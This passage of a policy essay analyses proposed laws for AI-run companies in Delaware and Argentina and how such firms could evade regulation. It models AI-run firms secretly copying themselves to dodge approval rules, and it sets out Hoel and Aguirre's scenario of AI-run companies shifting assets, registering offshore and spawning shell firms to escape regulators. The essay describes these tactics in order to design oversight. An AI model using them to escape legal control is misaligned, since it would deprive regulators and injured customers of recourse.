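Delaware's draft bill contains several of the rules in the table. It would let AI agents manage a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, in a 30-month test program. Each company would have a single owner, who would lose limited liability if the company had too little capital, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. The bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require applicants to pay a fee, file a wind-down plan and swear that they can terminate the AI agent.

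Supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity makes an AI system's conduct traceable and gives injured people someone to sue. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, objects that the plan would help owners escape liability, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026). The draft lends some support to this objection because applicants to the test program must be entities, a term that excludes individuals, so the owner answerable for the AI-run company would be another company. Customers' protection would then depend largely on how much capital the state required.

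The program would produce excellent evidence on selection because applicants must let the state audit all relevant records, including all of the AI agent's inputs and outputs. But many of the records submitted to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), so outside investigators might never see them. As of November 19, no legislator had introduced the bill.

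Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent legislators a more permissive bill in May. It would create "non-human corporations", which could operate without human shareholders but would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners (PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026)). Milei argues that businesses run by AI systems cannot exist without limited liability, because the systems use independent judgment in unpredictable conditions. If Argentina passes the bill, owners who dislike another country's rules will be able to register in Argentina instead.

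### How an imperfect rule selects for evasion

Suppose a country requires approval for every copy of an AI-run firm. Of 1,000 firms, 990 comply, and their number stays constant. The other ten copy themselves secretly, and their number would grow by 30 percent a year without enforcement. Inspectors find and close a tenth of them each year, which reduces that growth to 17 percent. If there are enough customers for all the firms, the evaders will make up 5 percent of them after ten years and more than half after thirty.

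The rule still does some good. Without it, if the total number of firms had grown by 30 percent a year, there would be about 13,800 after ten years instead of 1,040. Control also doesn't have to be perfect, as Müller and colleagues suggest. If inspectors closed more than about 23 percent of the evaders each year, the number of evaders would fall. But inspectors would have to close the firms that hide best at that rate too. If they closed only 5 percent of one variety each year, it would still grow by 23.5 percent a year.

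Fines can also fail to deter a company with few assets. Hoel and Aguirre warn that an AI-run company will break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, since nobody faces prison. Suppose a bookkeeping firm can gain $20,000 by breaking a rule and has a 10 percent chance of being caught. A fine of $200,000 would cancel the expected gain. But if the firm has only $8,000 and its owner is not liable, it can lose at most $8,000, so the expected cost is $800.

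Firms can also escape legal limits by forming new companies. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a corporation that sets up a second one, which is meant to do something illegal and then cease to exist, leaving nobody to punish. British law restricts a milder version of this by normally barring a director of a company that goes into insolvent liquidation from helping to run another with a similar name for five years. An AI-run firm could get around this rule by choosing a different name and hiring a different director.

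Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of AI-run companies using all of these methods together. The companies register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves the assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. A ban on legal personhood for AI systems, which at least four American states have, would not help, because each company would be an ordinary company run by software.

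Rules that apply wherever a firm sells would be harder to escape than rules that apply only where it registers. Hoel and Aguirre therefore want every company that operates in a country to have an identifiable human with real control over it. They concede that they have not worked out how far a country can restrict companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The same person's name on hundreds of firms would be one warning sign of this practice.

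### Costs to ordinary firms

A $500 registration fee would equal more than eight months' income for an AI-run firm that makes $60 a month, so it would discourage the weakest copies. It would also discourage people with very small businesses, such as someone who sells cakes at weekends. A fee that started at $50 and doubled with each additional company would cost most founders little, while an owner of ten companies would pay $51,150 in total. But that owner would have a reason to register some of the companies in friends' names.

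An expiring charter would make it harder for a firm to borrow beyond its end date. It could also harm customers, because a firm that must close in December has less reason to protect its reputation in November and might refuse refunds it would otherwise have paid. A ceiling on cash would hurt honest firms with unsteady income the most.

Legislators could spare other businesses by applying these rules only to AI-run firms. They would then have to define "AI-run", and a firm could avoid the label by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision. Limiting the rules this way would give firms a reason to hide how they work, which would spoil the data investigators need.

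### Whether existing owners and insolvency law are enough

The case for keeping the law as it is today is fairly strong. Known companies own the main AI-run businesses and can switch them off. Owners generally want cash paid out to them. Insolvency law closes firms that can't pay their debts, and creditors can often recover assets that a failing firm gave away. Courts can hold owners liable when they use a company for fraud. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that AI systems can take part in commerce without becoming legal persons. New limits would impose burdens immediately, and their benefits are uncertain because nobody has yet measured selection for self-perpetuation among AI-run firms.

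This argument is weakest for profitable firms. Insolvency law does not stop a solvent firm from hoarding cash or making it hard for customers to leave, and an owner who profits from those customers has little reason to intervene.

Rules requiring a liable human and a tested shutdown are the easiest to justify now. They place little burden on an owner who already controls the firm, and they would help with ordinary accidents such as Knight Capital's. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have acted for two thousand years through human officeholders who could be legally questioned and replaced. Payout rules and expiring charters burden honest firms more, so the case for them depends on evidence that retained wealth or long life is spreading harmful traits.

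If a country adopts expiring charters, investigators should track where each closed firm's customers, software and money go. Suppose 100 firms expire and 80 new ones open within a month with the same software and most of the same customers. The company register would record 100 closures, even though 80 of those businesses had continued under new firms.
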